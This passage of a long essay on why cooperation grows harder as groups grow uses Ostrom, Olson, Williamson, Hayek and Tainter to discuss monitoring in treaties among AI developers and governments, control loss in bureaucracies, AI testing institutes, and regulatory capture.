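The other assumption is perfect monitoring. Suppose instead that monitors have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing each honest party in each round. At least one false accusation then occurs in about 3 per cent of rounds with three parties (1 − 0.99³) and about 63 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a single accusation ends the agreement, three honest parties can expect it to last about 34 rounds, but 100 will usually lose it in the first or second. For their agreement to last as long, the 100 would need monitors about 33 times less likely to wrongly accuse each honest party.

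The parties could respond by becoming more tolerant. If 100 of them agree to stop only when six or more accusations come in the same round, accidents will end the agreement in only about one round in 1,900. But five parties could then cheat at once without consequence, as long as nobody else was accused.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found a similar dilemma in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), which models how cooperation might spread through a population by natural selection. In the model, reciprocators keep cooperating only if enough other members of their group cooperated last time. Strict reciprocators, who require nearly everyone to cooperate, can't spread while they are rare, because hardly any group contains enough of them. Tolerant ones can spread more easily from small numbers, but free riders exploit them. As groups grow, the conditions under which reciprocity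 can evolve become extremely narrow. Governments can negotiate and plan, so their position is less bleak, but they too must choose how much cheating to tolerate.

Having more parties therefore weakens an agreement mainly by making monitoring worse. Better monitoring also makes the threat of punishment more believable, because parties who know exactly who cheated can punish that party alone, and don't have to choose between forgiving it and wrecking the whole agreement. Olson partly anticipated this, writing that a group could publicise each member's contribution so that the effort would not collapse from imperfect knowledge, though he knew of no group that had gone much beyond improving information.

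### How some large groups manage it

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people had solved these problems without an outside ruler. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages and farming communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a 1517 rule let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone could easily check this by counting cows.

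Ostrom identified eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby.
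- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Larger systems have several layers, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Small first penalties are a good way to deal with false alarms. A farmer who pays a trivial fine for something he didn't do will grumble, but he probably won't stop maintaining the canal.

Nesting the parties in groups reduces the monitoring required. If 100 parties all monitor each other, there are 4,950 pairs to monitor. If they form ten groups of ten, with members monitoring each other within each group and the groups monitoring each other as units, there are 495. This resembles Olson's federation of small groups. It works only if each group can answer for its members, because the other nine groups no longer monitor those members directly.

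Ostrom's cases show that people who share a resource can sometimes preserve it without an outside ruler, but they are weaker evidence about treaties. The communities ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and each was within a single country. Their members expected to live side by side for generations and could often see what their neighbours took. Data centres are harder to inspect than pastures, and frontier AI developers have known each other for only a few years.

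### Penalties for staying out

A second approach is to penalize states that don't join. In the treaty model, a state gains *c* − *b* by staying out, which is 1.5 when *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, so any larger penalty makes joining the better choice. The required penalty is the same for 100 states as for three, and it is small compared with the 97.5 that each of the 100 would gain from full cooperation.

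A treaty enforced by trade penalties is hard to start because the penalties are weak when there are few members. Suppose that each member can impose a penalty of 0.02 on each outsider, at no cost to itself. Three members can impose a combined penalty of only 0.06, which is too small to persuade anyone to join. With 75 members the combined penalty reaches 1.5, and every outsider will want to join. Once all 100 states are members, any state that left would face 99 penalties, or 1.98 in total, so full membership is stable. But a membership of three is also stable, so the treaty can remain stuck at that size.

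William Nordhaus applied the idea to global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. In Nordhaus's simulations, agreements without penalties achieved minimal cuts at best, but fairly small tariffs could sustain a large club that cut emissions deeply.

Barrett is more doubtful about trade penalties, because they usually hurt the states that impose them. Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with non-members, and Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move abroad. For climate change, he considered it practically impossible to calculate the emissions from making every traded product. Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids that calculation, but it also hits goods with little connection to emissions. In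 *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate, and suggested separate agreements on individual gases.

This approach may suit AI better than it suits the climate. Advanced chips are expensive and easy to withhold from a particular country, so members could reward participation with something outsiders badly want. As with climate policy, a government that restrained its own developers would fear production moving abroad as customers switched to foreign ones. However, a ban on chip sales costs the seller money and gives the buyer a strong reason to develop its own chips.

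### Counting the essential parties in AI

How many parties an AI agreement needs depends on what it is supposed to do. These are rough counts for late 2026.

| Aim of the agreement | Essential parties | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the training of the most capable models | The leading developers, and the governments that can bind them | About four companies and two governments |
| Limit the supply of advanced chips | The governments of the countries that design and make them or supply the machinery | About five, plus China as its own chips improve |
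| Stop a dangerous capability from spreading | Every developer that could publish a model with that capability | Dozens, and probably rising |
| Control how people use published models | Everyone with a copy | Nobody knows |

The top row is a small group. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index of general capability, with Google's best model close behind. The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above the best models OpenAI and Google had at the time, but below Anthropic's, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Newer American models have since moved ahead,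 but an agreement that left Moonshot out would have a serious gap.

The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi model, so anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi on 3 December at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. If the three leading American companies had all stopped that day and Moonshot had kept up its pace, it would have caught up with their public models in roughly three months. The real gap is probably wider, because the American companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Moonshot might also slow down without American models to learn from. Even so, a year-long pause would need Moonshot's cooperation, and therefore China's.

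Competition for customers makes each developer more important to an agreement. Olson pointed out that when firms collude to keep prices high, one firm outside the deal can take the business the others give up, so the deal often needs every firm in the market. A pause in AI development has the same weakness. Each developer is therefore essential and can't free ride, but it has a lot of bargaining power and can hold out for better terms. Olson thought theory could not predict whether a group of this size would succeed.

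Among governments, the United States is easily the largest member in Olson's sense. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 per cent in China. The United States could therefore restrain most of the world's AI computing by itself. But foreign developers would then catch up, so the comparison with the farmer who owns half the marsh holds only if the United States would gain from restraint whatever China did.

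The chip supply chain depends on a few countries. American companies design most of the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. South Korea supplies much of the memory and Japan much of the other equipment. Any agreement to limit supply would have to include most of these countries. China also has its own chipmakers, including Huawei, and as their products improve, the other five governments become less able to limit supply without China's cooperation.

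A third approach, stopping a dangerous capability from spreading, needs far more parties, and the main reason is open-weight models. Estimates of how far they trail the closed ones vary with the test:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026.
- In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which came out in October, shortly before Kimi's weights did.
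- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide.

An agreement among the closed developers alone would thus delay the spread of a new capability by between three and ten months. To delay it for longer, the agreement would have to cover every company able to publish a comparable model, and there are many more of those. A single refusal could defeat it, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

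Once a model's weights are published, an agreement on its use would have to cover everyone with a copy and enough computing power to run it. In one of Epoch AI's experiments, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome, but it used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. No treaty could include everyone who can afford such an attack. Smaller models spread even further, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, those that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

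Cheaper training would add parties to some agreements but not others, even if nobody published any weights. The leading companies keep spending more, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. So the number of companies that can train the best model may stay small while the number that can train a model as good as today's best keeps rising. An agreement that covered only the frontier could keep roughly the same membership for years, but one that banned models above a fixed level of danger would have to admit new parties as costs fell, and each would make monitoring harder. If each party had a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm in any round, going from four parties to 40 would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 4 per cent to 33 per cent.

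Governments can offset some of this difficulty by nesting agreements. If the United States and China each answered for the companies on their own territory, a treaty between them would have two parties, however many developers each country had. Each country's regulator would still have to monitor all of its developers, and each government would have to trust the other's regulator or find a way to check its work.

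## How large administrations lose information and grow costly

Even a treaty between only the United States and China would leave two national administrations to monitor the developers. In each one, inspectors would report to supervisors, supervisors to directors and directors to a minister, and orders would travel down the same chain. Economists use the term "control loss" for what is lost between the levels, including the leader's intentions that subordinates fail to carry out and the subordinates' information that never reaches the leader.

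The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed how quickly such losses can build up. In one demonstration, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

### How much survives the chain

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this idea to explain why companies don't grow for ever. In the simplest version of the model, each level of an organisation carries out a fixed fraction α of what the level above intended, so αᵏ of the leader's intent survives *k* levels. If α is 90 per cent, 73 per cent survives three levels and 48 per cent survives seven.

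An organisation can tolerate some loss as long as the extra workers produce more than they cost. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, a worker who did exactly what the leader wanted would produce $1 of value, and every worker costs 60 cents whatever he does.

| Levels below the top | Workers | Intent that survives | Value produced | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | $9 | $6 | $3 |
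| 2 | 100 | 81% | $81 | $60 | $21 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | $729 | $600 | $129 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | $6,561 | $6,000 | $561 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | $59,049 | $60,000 | −$951 |

This organisation should stop at four levels. A fifth would bring in 90,000 more workers and turn a gain into a loss.

The limit is sensitive to α, the share that survives each level. If α is 95 per cent instead of 90, the best size rises from four levels to nine, which would mean a billion workers. Control loss might therefore cap an organisation at the size of a small town or never matter in practice, and only a careful measurement of α could settle which.

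Managers can also reduce the number of levels by taking on more subordinates. With ten subordinates each, a million workers need six levels, but with a hundred each they need only three. Each manager would have a tenth as much time for each subordinate, so α would probably fall. If it fell from 90 to 80 per cent, 51 per cent would survive the three levels, slightly less than the 53 per cent that would survive six levels at the original α.

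Large companies seem to suffer from their size. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, tested a later version of Williamson's theory on 784 large American manufacturers. Diseconomies of scale reduced the manufacturers' growth and profits, although economies of scale increased both. A government agency has no profits to lose, so it may keep growing past the point where a company would stop.

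The loss Williamson described occurs even if everyone is honest and wants the same thing. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the American Foreign Service, thought that officials' ambitions made it worse. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Tullock called the garbling of messages "whispering down the lane" and expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. He also pointed out that an agency has no profits by which to judge who is doing well, so promotion depends heavily on pleasing one's superior. A subordinate who wants promotion therefore has a reason to leave out bad news.

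*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) argues that officials at the top may receive a picture that is far too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions. Biased errors like these are worse than random ones, because asking again doesn't correct them. Suppose that inspectors find 100 serious faults, and each of five levels leaves out the most embarrassing tenth of what it receives. The minister hears of about 59 faults, and a second report through the same chain will give the same number.

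### Ways round the chain

Downs thought that leaders needed duplicate channels of information and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though both look wasteful. A minister who telephones a few inspectors each month will soon notice that they have found more faults than the official report contains. But these checks cost money. Downs proposed a "law" that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. His examples included the General Accounting Office, which audited the rest of the American government.

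Unannounced audits may be cheaper. Suppose an inspector can save $100 of effort by skipping a check, and would lose $2,000 if an auditor caught him. If auditors examine one check in ten at random, skipping costs him $200 on average, so he does the work. If he knows which check they will examine, he can do that one properly and skip the other nine. The number of levels between him and the minister doesn't change this calculation. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, found that when employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit a company's size. Tullock also favoured unannounced reviews. They work well against laziness and dishonesty, but they do less about honest misunderstanding, because an inspector who has misunderstood his orders doesn't know he has anything to fear.

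A leader can avoid some of the misunderstanding by telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* compared control over how people behaved with control over what they produced, using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, while control over output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. So α can vary within an organisation, and it can be high for tasks whose results are easy to measure.

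Regulators often can't count their results the way a post office counts the letters it delivers. Nobody can count the accidents that a safety agency prevented. The agency can count its inspections instead, so its staff may carry out many easy ones.

A federal structure shortens the chain by letting local governments make more decisions. Tullock recommended wider use of local government partly for this reason. He also warned that some tasks may require a hierarchy too large to achieve the coordination they need. Local governments can't easily take over such tasks if they involve preventing harm that crosses local borders, as harm from a dangerous AI model would.

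### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Even with a perfect chain of command, a central authority would lack some knowledge, because people on the spot know things they could never put in a report. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on half-loaded steamers. The space is valuable only to someone who knows about it before the ship sails. A central planner would have to work from statistics, which lump ships together despite differences, such as location and condition, that the decision may depend on.

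Hayek's remedy was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. But prices reflect only the costs that buyers or sellers pay. If a company sells an AI model that helps criminals attack hospitals, and neither the company nor its customers pay for the damage, the model's price won't reflect that damage.

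Hayek also accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. A small team of such experts can test in a laboratory whether an AI model can find flaws in banking software. But how thousands of companies have fitted the model into their own offices is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no centre could collect. A central regulator should therefore be much better at judging what models can do than at supervising everything people do with them.

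James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what can happen when a government acts on its simplified picture. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, retells Scott's best-known example, the "scientific forestry" of eighteenth-century Prussia. Officials cleared mixed forests and planted identical Norway spruces in straight rows, because spruce gave the most timber. The rows were easy to count and tax, and the first crop did well. Later crops did badly because they lacked the old forest's undergrowth, insects and variety of trees, which had kept the soil fertile and limited the damage from pests and storms but did not appear in the timber accounts.

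Scott didn't think simplification alone was enough to cause a disaster. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his four conditions for one: a society that officials can read easily, planners with great faith in redesigning it, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. Scott called the planners' faith high modernism, and *Scott's social imagination* (2010) describes it as common among twentieth-century city planners, agricultural experts and revolutionaries. Where courts and newspapers can object, a crude rule usually does less damage before somebody changes it.

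AI regulators use crude rules too. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can check that number easily. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that models have also gained new abilities by using more computing power to answer questions after training. A threshold for training alone could miss a model that became dangerous in this way, and could also catch many that aren't dangerous.

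W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control systems, gave a more abstract account of what a regulator needs. His law of requisite variety relates the number of possible disturbances to the number of available responses. Suppose an inspector faces nine kinds of fault and has three remedies, and no remedy has the same result for two different faults. Whichever remedies he chooses, the nine faults will lead to at least three different results (9 ÷ 3). He would need nine remedies to get the same good result every time.

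Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the law as

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

where V measures the number of possibilities on a logarithmic scale. K stands for buffering, meaning whatever absorbs disturbances without any action by the regulator. With enough buffering, a very simple regulator can cope with a complicated world. A bacterium has only two responses to its surroundings, to move about randomly either more or less, and these are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison.

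Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that it can blind designers to other options. The criticism is fair, because the law follows from the assumption that one response can't produce the same result for different disturbances, and some responses do. A regulator that refuses to license a model prevents many possible misuses at once, including ones it has never thought of, but it also prevents all the good uses. So a regulator with little expertise still has a few effective responses, but they are likely to be very blunt.

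### Two weeks from the capital

For most of history, distance was a more obvious obstacle than the number of levels. Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, studied 20 empires and concluded that they tend to stop growing when their edges are about 14 days' travel from the capital by the fastest transport available. Inca runners could reach Cuzco from the furthest frontier in 14 days, and Persian couriers needed about 15 to reach the remotest parts of their empire.

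A limit of roughly this kind makes sense, because if a message takes 14 days each way, a ruler waits four weeks to learn whether an order worked, and a disloyal governor has nearly as long to raise an army. Marchetti and Ausubel have a stranger explanation. They think prehistoric men had to renew their hierarchies once every lunar month, and admit that this is a "daring anthropological leap".

Their own figures also show that the rule fits only loosely. Persian couriers covered the 1,600-mile Royal Road in a week, so they could have covered 3,200 miles of similar road in two. A circle with that radius would cover about 83 million square kilometres, roughly 15 times the area of the Persian Empire. The rule therefore fits only if journeys over lesser roads were much slower, and those journeys are harder to document. Marchetti and Ausubel also warn that historians' maps of empires are uncertain.

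The Spanish and British empires broke the rule by delegating. A viceroy could respond to a local rebellion without waiting months for instructions. Marchetti and Ausubel call this solution weak and dangerous, because a deputy with that much power may stop obeying. For example, the Portuguese royal court moved to Brazil to escape Napoleon, and after the king went home, his son declared Brazil independent in 1822. The Persian kings had protected themselves better by sending inspectors to tour the empire and report on local conditions, so they didn't have to rely on what governors said about themselves.

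Faster transport and communication have removed the limit that slow travel placed on the size of empires. Marchetti and Ausubel infer from air travel that a global empire is now possible and might appear within a couple of generations. But the British and French empires broke up after they had acquired the telegraph and the aeroplane, so slow travel can't have been the only limit. The telegraph sped up messages between levels of administration but didn't reduce the number of levels. A minister who can receive reports instantly from ten thousand offices still has time to read only a few of them.

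### Tainter's theory of diminishing returns

Downs noticed that an administration that loses information can hire more people to recover it. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding offices, rules, specialists and levels of command. Early additions usually achieve a lot for their cost, because people try the cheapest and most effective solutions first. Later ones cost more and achieve less. Societies rarely abolish the old offices, so the cost keeps rising until they spend nearly everything they produce on maintaining what they already have. A drought or invasion that an earlier generation would have survived then causes a collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity.

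Rome is his most detailed case. Its early conquests more than paid for themselves. After seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Romans stopped taxing citizens in Italy, and later conquests in Asia Minor and Syria raised the state's income much further. By the reign of Augustus, Rome had few rich neighbours left that it could afford to conquer. It had spent the treasure but still had to pay soldiers and officials to hold the land, mostly out of taxes on each year's harvest.

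From Nero onwards, emperors met emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. A denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and contained less than 5 per cent by about AD 270. Diocletian took power in 284, after half a century of civil wars and invasions. He enlarged the army and roughly doubled the number of provinces, which required many more officials. Taxes rose to pay for this, but the extra money only kept the empire going, whereas the early republic's spending on war had brought in new wealth. Tainter argues that peasants abandoned poorer land, the population didn't recover from the plagues, and the western provinces had little in reserve when the invasions of the fifth century came. Some of their inhabitants may have been better off once they no longer had to pay for the empire.

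The eastern half of the empire is a serious problem for this account, because it had the same laws, offices and tax system as the western half yet lasted almost a thousand years longer. Peter Heather, a historian of the late empire, also cites archaeological evidence that the countryside of many provinces was flourishing in the fourth century, after Diocletian's reforms. He puts much more weight on the invasions. When the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the western government lost its richest source of tax, and it would have been short of money after that however efficiently it spent.

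Both accounts could be partly right, because a state with bigger reserves might have recovered North Africa. Historians have no agreed way to measure complexity, so they can't settle how much it contributed. They would also need to measure what each addition achieved, which is difficult even today. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that American administrative regulations grew by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000. But a page count gives the same weight to a page that banned lead in petrol as to one about the layout of a form. Schunck and colleagues describe the evidence on how complexity changes over time as scarce.

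### A society made of workers and administrators

To see how the theory might work in detail, Schunck and colleagues simulated a society of 400 members, with random links between them.

1. Everyone starts as a worker and produces energy, which stands for everything the society needs.
2. In each round, a random shock reduces the available resources, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.
3. If energy per head falls below what the society needs, it promotes one well-connected worker to administrator.
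4. An administrator produces nothing, but makes every worker linked to him more productive. A second administrator adds nothing for a worker who already has one.
5. Administrators never go back to being workers.

The fourth rule produces the diminishing returns. If any two members have a 2 per cent chance of a link, the first administrator is linked to about eight workers and makes them more productive. Once there are 100 administrators, only about 40 of the 300 remaining workers have no link to one. The next administrator is linked to fewer than one of those 40 on average, and the appointment takes one worker out of production. Production falls, the next shock is more likely to cause a shortage, and the society responds by appointing another administrator. This continues until all 400 members are administrators and nobody produces anything.

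The simulated society can avoid collapse if administrators raise workers' output by more, which was the most important influence on how long it survived, or if members change jobs at random. When at least one member on average switches in each round, collapse becomes unlikely because some administrators keep becoming workers again. When about eight members switched per round, the society settled with slightly more than half its members as administrators. It then produced only about half the energy it needed, and survived because the model doesn't let members starve.

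The simulation shows that Tainter's mechanism is consistent and how fast it could operate, but it can't show that real societies work this way. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that collapse is "hardwired into the system" in the basic version, because administrators can never return to work. They also assume that a society responds to every shortage by appointing an administrator, and that it has no new technology, trade or population growth.

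*Simulating Society Transitions* (Xu, Yang and Li, 2013) reaches a more optimistic result from different assumptions. It models a society of occupations that help one another, as a blacksmith helps a farmer by making tools. More occupations and more links between them make the society more productive. Depending on the circumstances, it can stand still, grow or collapse. But Xu and colleagues assumed that no occupation directly harms another, reasoning that people would soon get rid of one that did. This assumption rules out Tainter's expensive officials. In both models, the effect of an extra office follows largely from what the researchers assumed an office does.

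New energy sources and technologies are the most important omission from the simple version of Tainter's theory. Coal and oil greatly increased what each worker could produce, and industrial states now support administrations that Diocletian's empire could not have afforded. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy can support more complexity, but expects the relief to be temporary because the extra wealth creates new demands. Societies can also simplify. After losing its richest provinces to the Arabs in the seventh century, the Byzantine Empire cut soldiers' pay and came to support many of them with land. Tainter later described this as a rare case of a large state deliberately simplifying and surviving.

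Tainter's theory would help explain why states seem more likely to end as they age, but so would several other theories. It is more convincing as an explanation of why reserves run down than as a law that every large administration must collapse.

### What a large population helps and harms

Present-day governments provide better data than ancient empires. In *Population and Politics* (2020), John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal compared political units with very different populations and found that size had no single effect on how well they worked. Larger units tend to have more professional officials, more competitive elections and less concentrated power, while smaller ones tend to be more cohesive, with closer ties between citizens and their representatives.

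Taagepera found that the number of seats in a national assembly tends to be about the cube root of the country's population. By that rule, a country of a million people would have 100 representatives, one for every 10,000 people, while a country of a billion would have 1,000, one for every million. Citizens of the larger country would have far less chance of getting a representative's attention, even though its parliament is ten times as big.

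Larger countries have an advantage when a task needs rare skills. If one person in 100,000 can test an AI model for a certain danger, Iceland has about four such people and the United States has about 3,400. A testing laboratory also costs roughly the same whether it protects 400,000 people or 340 million, so the cost per person is lower in a larger country. Comparisons between countries can't completely separate the effects of population from those of wealth, history and geography, but a larger population would bring these two advantages in any country.

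A large government, or several governments acting together, should therefore do the specialised testing of models, while smaller units make the decisions that depend on local circumstances, such as how a hospital or school may use the models.

### What government AI institutes can see

Britain and the United States have both set up institutes that do specialised testing of AI models and advise their governments, but neither institute is a regulator. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both have depended largely on agreements with companies for access to models. Under agreements announced in August 2024, the American institute could examine major new models from Anthropic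 and OpenAI before and after their release.

The British and American AI institutes are small. In 2025 the British one had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress had allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. With ten subordinates per manager, 100 people need only two levels, so 81 per cent of the director's intent would survive even if a tenth were lost at each level. The institutes are also too new to have accumulated many obsolete offices. Control loss and Tainter's rising costs are therefore minor problems for them compared with finding out what is happening inside the AI companies.

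Kolt and colleagues describe a continuing information deficit in AI governance. By the time anyone properly understands what a model can do and how it affects the world, it may be too late to intervene. They want policymakers to have enough staff and money to act early, on incomplete evidence. They also suspect that people checking models by hand won't keep up.

The growth of computing power makes that suspicion plausible. The amount of computing capacity the world adds grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the work of testing grew as fast, an institute with 100 staff would need 625 after two years and nearly 1,600 after three. The work probably grows more slowly, because a team can run a good test on many models once it has designed it, and software can do some of the checking. But a government that fixes its institute's budget is relying on those savings being very large.

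More staff would not be enough without more access. A company knows what data it used, how its unreleased models behave, and what its employees use them for. Hayek observed that other people can use this sort of knowledge only with the active cooperation of whoever has it. A company that chooses which version of a model to hand over, and when, is in much the same position as an official reporting to a superior in Downs's theory. It may be honest and still tend to present the version that makes it look safest. An institute could guard against this by choosing which models to examine, without giving notice, and by talking directly to the engineers, but the company would have to agree to both unless the law required it to.

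An institute would also have little time to examine a new closed model. The best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months, so if the examination took three months, people could download an open-weight model of similar ability at about the time the institute finished its report.

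## How institutions come to serve insiders

A company that shows an AI institute only its best-behaved models may mislead officials who are still trying to protect the public. But an institution can also stop trying to protect the public. In regulatory capture, a regulator keeps inspecting and licensing companies, but largely for their benefit. Capture makes an institution ineffective but rarely ends it. Competition for power among a society's elites is a greater threat to an institution's survival, and may have ended many states.

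### Why companies organise before their customers do

Suppose five companies sell to 100 million customers, and a rule that keeps out new competitors lets them charge each customer $2 a year more. Together, the customers lose $200 million a year, and each company gains $40 million. A company would pay a large team of lobbyists to keep the rule. For a customer, an hour spent writing to a legislator is worth more than the $2 at stake, and the letter would probably change nothing.

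In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Industries want things that only a state can give them, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more lorries, and lower limits where the railways had more short-distance traffic to lose.

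A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. His colleague Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's version, a politician wants support from both the industry and its customers, so he rarely gives the industry everything it asks for. In the example above, he might let the companies charge an extra $1, because the second dollar would lose him more votes among customers than it gained him from the companies.

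According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman also pointed out that rules that improve safety can still help big companies. Large drug makers can afford the American approval process much more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the banking reforms of 2010. If a safety test for AI models cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the test, while a company with $20 million would spend half. The test might still be worth having, so a rule that suits the largest companies isn't proof that they captured the regulator.

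American aviation fit Stigler's theory for forty years and then contradicted it. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes from 1938 and let no new company join the major national carriers. In 1978 Congress deregulated the industry although most of the big airlines objected, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

### Interest groups in old, stable countries

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson asked what happens to a whole economy as such groups accumulate. Even small groups take time to organise, so a country that has been stable for a century will have more of them than one that has just had a revolution. Most will seek a bigger share of the national income rather than a bigger income for everybody, because of how the costs and benefits are divided between the group and the rest of society.

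Suppose a group's members earn 1 per cent of the national income, and a policy would bring them $1 million. They bear only 1 per cent of any damage it does to the economy, so they gain unless the total damage exceeds $100 million. A group whose members earned half the national income would turn against the same policy once the damage passed $2 million. Olson therefore thought that very broad organisations did less harm than narrow ones.

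Mancur Olson predicted that a country's growth would slow as narrow interest groups multiplied, and that it would be fastest in a stable period after an upheaval had destroyed those groups. His best-known examples were West Germany and Japan, which grew much faster than Britain after the Second World War.

Later tests have given him only moderate support:

- Olson's own figures showed that older American states had more union members and slower growth. He dated the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data for the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly.
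- Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted the interest groups in 86 countries and found that countries with more of them tended to grow more slowly.
- Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 studies and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported".
- Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined the results of earlier studies statistically, and suggested that the theory is too complex for this kind of test.

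Few of these studies isolate Olson's explanation. As Heckelman notes, only a handful directly tested whether groups accumulate in stable societies. Most looked at growth instead. But Germany, Japan and the American South may have grown quickly partly because they were poorer than their rivals after their wars, and poor regions can catch up by copying what richer ones already do. Some researchers now assume Olson's mechanism. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* uses the ages of American states to estimate that 10 per cent more regulatory restrictions cut a typical state's growth rate by about a seventh. If older states grow more slowly for some other reason, that estimate is too high.

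### More candidates than positions

In Olson's and Stigler's theories, insiders cooperate to take from everyone else, but insiders may also fight each other. Peter Turchin argues that states break down when they produce more would-be leaders than they have positions for. He calls this surplus "elite overproduction". The idea is part of his wider demographic-structural theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone.

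Suppose a kingdom has 1,000 high offices and 1,000 families who expect to hold one. If the number of families grows by 1.35 per cent a year and the number of offices stays the same, there will be two families for every office after about 52 years and nearly four after a century. The disappointed families have money, education and followers, so they are far more dangerous to the government than the same number of hungry peasants, and eventually they form factions and fight.

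*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, James Bennett's simulation of Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, turns this idea into rules that a computer can follow:

1. The map consists of regions of about 25,000 square kilometres, and states act every two years.
2. Everyone is born a farmer or a warrior and stays one. Warriors get 5 per cent of what the land can support.
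3. A state annexes a neighbouring region if it can bring 20 per cent more warriors there than the defender. Fewer warriors reach places far from its central depot.
4. Population grows by 1.35 per cent a year at first, and more slowly as the land fills up.
5. When the warriors in any region reach 85 per cent of the number it can support, the state splits at random into two, which go to war.
6. Steppe nomads with cavalry threaten nearby states, which respond by becoming better at war and can then grow much larger.

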